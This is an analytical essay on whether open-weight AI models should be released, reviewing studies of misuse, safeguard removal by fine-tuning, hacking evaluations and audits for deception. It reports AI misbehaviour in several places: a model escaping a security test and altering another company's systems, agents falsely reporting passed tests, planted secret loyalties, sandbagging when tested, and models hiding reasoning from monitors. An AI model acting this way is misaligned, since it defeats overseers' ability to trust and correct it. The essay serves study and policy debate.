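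This seems right for the largest models today. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, so an attacker would probably have to rent machines from someone. The argument gets weaker as smaller models catch up, because an attacker could run one on a laptop without renting anything.

MacCarthy would require developers and servers abroad to pass the tests before selling in America, and would seek an agreement with China. Such an agreement may be more feasible than it sounds. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be open but also asked for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

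### Anthropic's case for restraint

Amodei accepts part of Krikorian's argument. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, he writes that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He objects to opening the weights of models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that might themselves act against people's wishes. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its open model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one or see who is still exploiting the flaw.

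Biology worries him most. He fears that a capable model may help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Attackers would therefore have an advantage even if defenders had the same model.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on when companies should release new models, suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than computer security does, but that refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology. In computer security, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, as Hugging Face's staff discovered. The case for keeping some models closed is therefore stronger in biology, where refusals would do the most good and anyone who downloaded a model could train them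 away.

Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban:

- **Chip controls.** The United States would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei believes that China cannot build models stronger than America's without American chips. Fewer chips would also mean fewer powerful models from developers outside American law.
- **Action against large-scale distillation.** He thinks distillation cannot put China ahead, but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier and so partly defeat the chip controls.
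- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He admits that the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

The first two measures mainly address his larger fear, that an authoritarian state will have the strongest AI. Only the third deals directly with the danger of releasing weights.

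Amodei agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but he disputes its two arguments about safety. He does not accept that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories were a little more careful than this suggests. They stated the benefit to defenders without qualification, but wrote only that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety. The remaining disagreement is over timing. Amodei wants evidence before release, while the signatories want to avoid restrictions until there is evidence of harm.

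Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, writes in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Whether that is fair depends on what the tests would require. Requiring every release to be reversible, for instance, would in effect ban open weights. A test of what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards would be stricter for open models, but a model with little dangerous knowledge could still pass.

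Washington has not settled whether to review open models. In early August the White House planned to leave them out of its voluntary reviews, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. MacCarthy thought the exemption made no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken out of a security test and altered another company's systems, and the exemption would have excused the next version from review because Meta planned to publish its weights. By 13 August the administration was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models (PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026)). A month later it still had not published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

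### Release by capability

Many people want something between a free download and a closed service. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models of the near future might be too dangerous to release openly, although sharing software had usually done much more good than harm. But this October, Seger told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

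*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes basing a model's openness on its abilities, with developers opening it only as far as they can show it is safe. The paper gives an example of what happens without a common standard. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they were.

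In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a tiered system of access. Anyone could download models for teaching. Models for research would require users to register, with tighter controls on more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them. An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, intended field and evidence of safety. The most worrying of these factors would decide the tier, so a mediocre model that could acquire money and launch other agents by itself would still face strict controls.

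Toh and Jain reserve the top tier for models "at or near the frontier", which shifts as models improve. Help with engineering smallpox will be as dangerous in three years as it is now, even if the model that gives it is well behind the frontier by then. According to Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, OpenAI released an open model in 2025 partly because it was weaker than the company's closed ones. That is reassuring only if defenders have already used the stronger models to prepare. Toh and Jain partly avoid the problem of a shifting frontier by relying mainly on tests for dangerous abilities to assign models to the top tier.

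### Delayed release

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner doubts that anyone can hold back a dangerous ability permanently. She explains that the first model to reach a given level may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model often runs on a good gaming chip. A government trying to stop this would have to monitor more and more people, and its efforts would become less effective over time.

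She calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Society could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their networks. She favours modest delays in open releases because they lengthen the buffer. She applies this argument only to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

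Delaying access to a model helps only if it holds up people who would misuse it. If a company keeps a model closed, a spy agency may steal it, distil it or find a foreign substitute, while a small hospital has to wait. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models these delays by assuming that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

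After a year without a release, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders. Releasing the model at the start would have given access to the other 39% of attackers and the other 50% of defenders. By this measure, secrecy holds back defenders more than attackers. But amateur criminals have almost no other way to get such a model, so release would give them nearly its full power. Commey also accounts for the fact that released weights can't be recalled. He compares controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is the best policy under some assumptions. His rates are assumptions too, so his analysis is most useful for showing what a regulator would need to measure.

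The head start works only if defenders finish installing their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need six months on average (an invented figure) and the release also comes after six months. With Commey's rate for attackers, defenders would succeed about 52% of the time. Releasing after a year would raise this to 64%, but even an endless delay would raise it only to 68%, because some attackers would find a substitute first. Helping defenders work faster may therefore do more good than delaying the release longer.

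### Access for vetted users

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. It gave its Mythos model to a small group, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI's programme admits more defenders, with different levels of access. Ee and Kraprayoon had recommended something similar a year before Glasswing, and in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) they say they think this approach gives defenders valuable time. But they estimate that open models are only about eight months behind the frontier, and they worry that hospitals and water companies may not have the staff to use a new security tool even if they are given one. Restricted access also makes a company's claims about its model harder to check.

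Universities have similar trouble. *After the Award* (2026) examines ten programmes that offer academics advanced models or compute. It points out that a programme may count an account as access even if the researcher can never use it with the data the project needs.

Özcan and colleagues would go further and let approved researchers download some weights, much as the UK Biobank lets approved scientists use its medical data. Researchers could then run experiments that a hosted service does not allow, but one leak would make the weights public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

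### What the two sides disagree about

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026), a computer scientist at Cornell University, says he thinks self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. He includes academics like himself, whose research depends on open models, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. He complains that people avoid two awkward subjects, money and China. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but someone has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model, and if open developers rely on distillation, the closed companies are paying part of the cost. China's government may be supporting open models as industrial policy. If so, he suspects, China's choices may settle the matter whatever Americans conclude.

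Artzi's complaint is a good reason to examine the speakers' predictions rather than the speakers themselves. Nearly everyone here accepts that open weights bring some benefits and some risks, but they disagree about four factual questions.

1. **Does release add to misuse?** What counts is the marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Krikorian thinks it is small because attackers have alternatives. Anthropic thinks it can be large, and in September it argued that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks.
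2. **Does release help outsiders check safety?** The letter's signatories expect many researchers to find faults that a company's own staff would miss. Amodei doubts that this necessarily leads to better safeguards.
3. **Does release spread power?** Konwinski fears a frontier that people can enter only with a company's permission. But a free model does not come with the chips to run it or the money to train the next one.
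4. **Would release slow the race or speed it up?** If rivals could copy the best model on the day it came out, companies might spend less on being first. They might also all start work on the next model from a stronger position.

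## Whether releasing weights adds to the danger of misuse

Krikorian and Anthropic disagree about how much a new open model helps attackers, and researchers have begun to measure this. The results suggest that the open models of 2025 added little to the danger from biological weapons. The open models of 2026 are noticeably increasing what attackers can do in computer security, but there is much less public evidence about their effect on biological weapons.

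### Marginal risk

A fraudster might use an open model to write convincing scam emails. But he could also write them himself, or get them from a closed model whose filters do not flag what looks like a polite letter from a bank. Releasing the open model therefore makes him only slightly more dangerous, even though it helps him commit a crime. Marginal risk means only this added danger. Zhang traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues.

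To assess the added danger, evaluators first describe the threat, including who the attackers are and how much skill and money they have. They then establish what those attackers could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Next they test how much better the attackers do with the new model. Finally they consider the defences, since a spam filter may stop a well-written scam as easily as a clumsy one.

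Whether releasing a model's weights appears to add danger can depend on the baseline it is compared with. An open release looks harmless beside the best closed models because they are usually stronger. Other open models are a fairer baseline, since a closed service may refuse an attacker's requests or close his account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models, helped write the framework.

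Small increases in risk can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every thousand amateurs who attempt an attack succeeds, and that each new open model makes success 10% more likely than the previous one did. After ten releases, 2.6 in a thousand would succeed, and after twenty, 6.7. Yet each of the twenty developers could truthfully report having raised the risk by only 10%. To catch this, evaluators would also have to compare the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

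### What changes when anyone can download a model

Few people have the skill to strip a downloaded model of its safeguards. But as Tse and colleagues explain, one capable team can remove them and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Retraining a model for an innocent purpose can also accidentally weaken its safeguards.

Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. By that standard, a model that is safe enough to offer as a monitored service might be too dangerous to publish.

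The refusal rates that developers report are much less informative. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That is useful to a school that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but a determined attacker would remove the refusals.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests models, found that even intact safeguards can have large gaps. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten practical tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse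 the model, because it did not remove any of the safeguards.

### Misuse so far

The clearest documented harm from open models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making it. A closed service can block such requests and ban the people who make them. Releasing the weights therefore added to the risk in this case, even though the models did not need to be especially advanced.

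The evidence about text models is less clear. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found some built for malicious tasks. But many people who download an uncensored model want it for fiction or out of curiosity, so the number of such models is a poor measure of the harm they cause.

Criminals misuse closed models too. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in cyberattacks. The companies know this partly because they can monitor customers' use of their services. Nobody has similar records for a model running on a criminal's own computer, so a count of published incidents would make closed models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are.

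In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is at least some evidence about the safety of the models available at the time. It is much weaker evidence about stronger models, because a model that cannot help with a weapon will not be misused for that purpose, however many people download it.

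### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had technical experts, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

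The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not decline. They then trained one version to do better at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to solve security puzzles that require breaking into a program.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of four biology tests. On the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that experts rarely write down), Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead. Zhang puts it 1.2 percentage points behind o3 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. On either account, the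 open model scored close to the closed one in this area. It still could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that was already available. In hacking, it did worse than o3, which was well below OpenAI's High level. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta similarly judged that releasing a later open model for programming was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons.

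OpenAI's method is much better than counting refusals, because it tests the model an attacker would end up with. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated the danger gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training, so it underestimated how dangerous they already were.

OpenAI's tests may understate the danger, though. They ran for a limited period with the methods of 2025, while an attacker can keep the weights for years and use methods invented later. The marginal risk was also low partly because DeepSeek and others had already released strong models. When each release is compared with the models already available, a series of small increases in risk can add up without anyone noticing.

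### Hacking tests of the 2026 models

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

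The agencies also told the models to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

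Compared with other open models, which is the fairer comparison, Kimi K3 added a meaningful amount of capability. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, less than six weeks before the date Moonshot had set for publishing Kimi K3's weights, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot did publish them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The agencies had switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so an attacker using the public versions would often get less help than these scores suggest. For someone whose account keeps getting blocked, a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful.

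Using an open model may also be cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones. A full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

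The agencies conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. Many dentists' offices and town councils would have networks like that. The tests do not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had known weaknesses and no staff watching for intruders, and the models began with access to it.

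Moonshot seems to have taken the problem seriously. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training while keeping general programming skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company aims not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because an open model that only equalled the best closed one would satisfy it while giving everyone skills that other companies offer only under supervision.

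### The novice biology trial

A model can score well on written biology questions without being much help in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI models. The other half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

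Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which is not a significant difference. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers when asked for specific genetic sequences and materials, and users found them less helpful by the end than in the second week.

But AI may still have helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also got further through the procedures. More of them than of the others reached each of the 22 recorded steps except one. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to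 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial could rule out an enormous advantage for novices but not a moderate one.

The trial used closed models, but its results are relevant to open ones because a closed model without filters is a fair stand-in for an open model of similar ability. Together with OpenAI's tests, the trial is good evidence that the open models of 2025 did not enable ordinary amateurs to make biological weapons. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who would make fewer beginner's mistakes and know better which answers to distrust.

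Even the reassurance about amateurs is weaker for newer models. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology. Companies take these precautions when they cannot rule out a danger, so the precautions don't prove that a novice would succeed.

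*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that scores on tests of tacit knowledge and biological design are still rising from one generation of models to the next. It also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then perform below their real ability.

Open models have improved as well. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, several months after the models in the novice trial and after OpenAI had begun treating one of its products as High in biology. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, so GLM-5.2 may be less dangerous than this suggests. The government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't settle how dangerous either model is in biology. CAISI checked how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, but not whether the answers were correct,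 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' with current open models would be far more informative than another set of written questions.

### Defences that could survive release

The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, since retraining cannot recover knowledge the model never had. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add later. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

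OpenAI had much less success. It cut several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss roughly in half and used a filter for hazardous material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an otherwise similar model whose data had not been cut this way. Halving the data may be too little, since the remaining half may still cover most of the subject. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering probably matter a lot, but developers publish too little about their methods for anyone to compare them properly.

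Filtering has other limits:

- **Search.** A model that never learned about a pathogen can still use information that its user gives it or that it finds online.
- **Useful knowledge.** A filtered model may write and calculate as well as before, but it could be a poor assistant for someone developing a vaccine.
- **Skills with two uses.** Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. It is unclear whether Moonshot can remove one ability and keep the other. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro through the same simulated network attack would be a good way to find out.

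Another approach is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Ideally, removing them would cost nearly as much as training a new model. Current methods fall far short of this, and a small amount of further training often defeats them. Some methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model seem only to hide it, according to Tse and colleagues. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive. Even that helps less than it might, because once one team removes the safeguards and shares the result, everyone else can download it.

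A third possibility is modular training. The developer would try to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during training, then publish the model without that part. Approved biologists could still use the complete version through a monitored service. This would avoid some of the waste of filtering, but it depends on how cleanly the knowledge separates. A model that is good at ordinary virology may be able to reconstruct much of what its developer removed.

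Since none of these defences is reliable, the order in which a developer releases a model matters. Z.ai let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives a developer several chances to change its mind before it publishes the weights, which it cannot undo.

### Attackers and defenders

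Supporters of open weights say that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The idea of marginal risk applies to this claim too, because defenders also have alternatives. An open model adds less to a hospital's security if the hospital can already use a good closed model to check its software, but it adds a great deal if the closed model keeps refusing legitimate work, as happened to Hugging Face's staff in July.

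The claim is most plausible for software. When someone finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the program. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A free download has a real advantage here, because there are far too many such organisations for a company to vet each one.

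However, a correction protects only the computers that receive it. A company that updates 99% of its 500 machines still has five that an attacker can enter. Zhang adds that defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. A faulty repair by an AI could crash a hospital's records system and harm patients, whereas an attacker whose AI fails can try again. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

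Open models may help attackers more than defenders at first, but help defenders of software in the long run. The outcome would depend heavily on how fast organisations install security fixes. Browsers, which update themselves, should do better than hospital scanners last updated in 2015.

The claim is much weaker in biology, because human immune systems can't be updated the way software can. Bengio and colleagues list defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for early signs of an outbreak and stockpiling medicines. These mostly require laws, laboratories and factories, which publishing a model's weights would not produce any faster. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

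AI could still speed up research on vaccines and treatments, and some of the scientists who do this work would benefit from open models. But they are far fewer than the people who keep computers secure, and most work for institutions that a developer can identify. A company could give them access to its strongest biological model without releasing the weights. Small laboratories, especially in poorer countries, would lose the most if companies overlooked them.

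## Whether open weights and tools let outsiders check safety

The open-weights letter also claims that outsiders can find faults in a downloadable model that its developer missed. How much they can find depends on their access and on which fault they are looking for. One of the most worrying faults is deception. Suppose a coding agent deletes the tests that a program failed, then tells its user that the program passed every test. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may have learned in training that reporting success is rewarded. An outside researcher would want to know which, because a model that has learned to deceive its users might also deceive the people checking it.

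### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditing techniques by the access they need. With black-box access, a researcher can only send requests and read the answers, as a paying customer does. With white-box access, a researcher can examine and alter the model's inner workings, as anyone can with downloaded weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results, which the weights don't contain in readable form.

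| What the researcher has | Tests for deception | What the researcher still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service | Set tasks where the truth is easy to check, and vary the wording and the stakes | Whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake |
| Weights | Read the model's internal activity, search automatically for triggers, retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities | What taught the model to behave this way |
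| Weights, training data and code | Find the lessons that rewarded lying, and repeat the training without them | How the company uses its unreleased models |

A customer could give the coding agent a thousand broken programs and count its false reports. This is useful evidence because it comes from the system people use, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum any auditor should have. But nobody can try every request, so a model that lies only when a certain company's name appears will pass until somebody types that name. A customer also can't tell whether a response comes from the model or from the filters around it.

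A researcher with a model's weights can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. By recording them during honest answers and deliberate lies, the researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The weights also let the researcher calculate which changes to a request would make the model most likely to lie, which is much faster than guessing. The researcher can also retrain the model. If it fails at a task but does it well after very little extra training, it may have been hiding the ability.

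A researcher who also has the training data and code can look for the cause. Perhaps the scoring program gave the coding agent full marks whenever it reported success, even if the tests had not run. The researcher could correct the scoring, train the model again and see whether the lies stopped. This would be the best evidence, but it would be very expensive for a large model, and few developers publish enough for anyone to try. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues also conclude that a proper science of managing these models' risks needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

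### What researchers have found with open models

In 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested probes on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3. The researchers trained a probe on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tried it on harder cases, including one where the model conceals insider trading. When they set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. Without the weights, they would have needed the developer's help for this experiment.

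The researchers still thought the probe was not good enough to be a robust defence. One problem is false alarms. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive (an invented figure), the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 lies in a million answers, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, so a second, more careful test would be needed to pick out the real ones.

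It is hard to confirm that a model has learned on its own to deceive, so researchers often plant a secret in one and see whether an auditor can find it. *AuditBench* (2026) trained hidden behaviours into models and then trained the models not to confess. It gave an AI auditor different tools and counted how often the auditor identified the behaviour. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models and made almost no difference for another. The most successful tools used other models to write many varied requests, and needed no access to activations.

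This result is evidence against the view that weights make auditing easy, but it doesn't show that access through a paid service is enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular party only under certain conditions. Auditors who could only send requests to the models failed to detect the loyalty unless they already knew whom it served. Even when they knew both the beneficiary and the trigger, the results were confusing. The smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40% of its conversations, while a model of the same size without this training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

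The two studies are compatible. Some of the *AuditBench* behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary answers, so an auditor who asks enough varied questions has a good chance of noticing them. A loyalty that appears only on cue doesn't show up in ordinary answers. Customers can discover for themselves if the coding agent exaggerates its success every day, but probably not if it lies only about programs that monitor AI agents.

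### Whether the results apply to stronger closed models

Open models are now close enough to the frontier for research on them to be relevant. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a nearly frontier model. Closed models work in broadly similar ways, so a company could try the same kinds of probe on its own models.

The results transfer less readily to other models. In *AuditBench*, how much a tool helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model, so a method that works on one version of an open model may fail on another and is even less sure to work on Claude. The researchers also put the secrets in these models deliberately, and deception that arises by accident in ordinary training may look different inside the model.

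Stronger models are also better at recognising tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model can tell when it is being tested, the absence of bad behaviour is no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposes training a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave well only when watched. This does not prove that the model uses the information, but auditors can use the result to judge how far to trust a clean test. Customers of a closed service cannot run this check because they cannot see the activations.

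A safety test's failures on open models are more likely to carry over to stronger models than its successes. If an audit misses a lie researchers planted in a small model, it would probably miss a subtler one in a stronger model. But an audit that catches every lie a small model tells might still miss those of a model that can detect the audit. Research on open models can therefore show that a company relies on a weak test, but it can't show that the company's best model is honest.

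### Tools and protocols that companies give away

Outsiders also need software to run their tests, and some of the best is free. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, which sends a set of tasks to a model, records the answers and scores them. Groups that use it don't have to write their own software, and their results are easier to compare. METR and others use it to run evaluations.

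Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is built on Inspect. One model plays a user, invents situations and tries to get the target to misbehave. Another model reads the transcripts and scores them for deception and other faults. The British institute used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher could use Petri to give the coding agent hundreds of imaginary jobs overnight. But Petri works by sending requests, and it was among the tools that failed to find the secret loyalty.

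The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open safety classifiers that sort text according to a policy the user writes. An online platform can use them to apply its own rules on harassment, for example. Discord and other companies helped test them. A researcher could write a rule against false reports of success and run thousands of the agent's transcripts through a classifier. The classifier might find reports that contradict the log, but this wouldn't show whether the agent had lied or made a mistake.

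The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and competitors including OpenAI and Google adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, so no single company controls it. A researcher can use the protocol to connect a model to a fake email account and record what the model does there, though the protocol was not designed for safety testing.

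Releasing these tools costs a company much less than releasing a frontier model's weights would. Anthropic even gains when its rivals adopt the protocol, because a tool that someone builds for ChatGPT will then work with Claude too. But if it published Fable's weights, any cloud company could sell the same model without paying to train it. The tools also reveal less than weights would, since someone can learn from Petri's code how Anthropic looks for deception, but not whether Claude deceives. OpenAI did publish weights for its classifiers, but they are specialised models that don't compete with its best ones.

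The gifts are therefore weak evidence that a company would make sacrifices for safety. They are still useful, and a good auditing tool may help outsiders more than the weights of an outdated model would. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors need to keep some tests secret.

### Models that stay inside the companies

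Outsiders can use these tools only on models they can access, and much of the current worry is about models they can't. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

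These sources say part of the trouble is the kind of deception that outsiders would most want to study. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch much of this by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for their monitors. Mills doesn't name the sources, and two dozen people may not be typical of companies with thousands of employees. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the account. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

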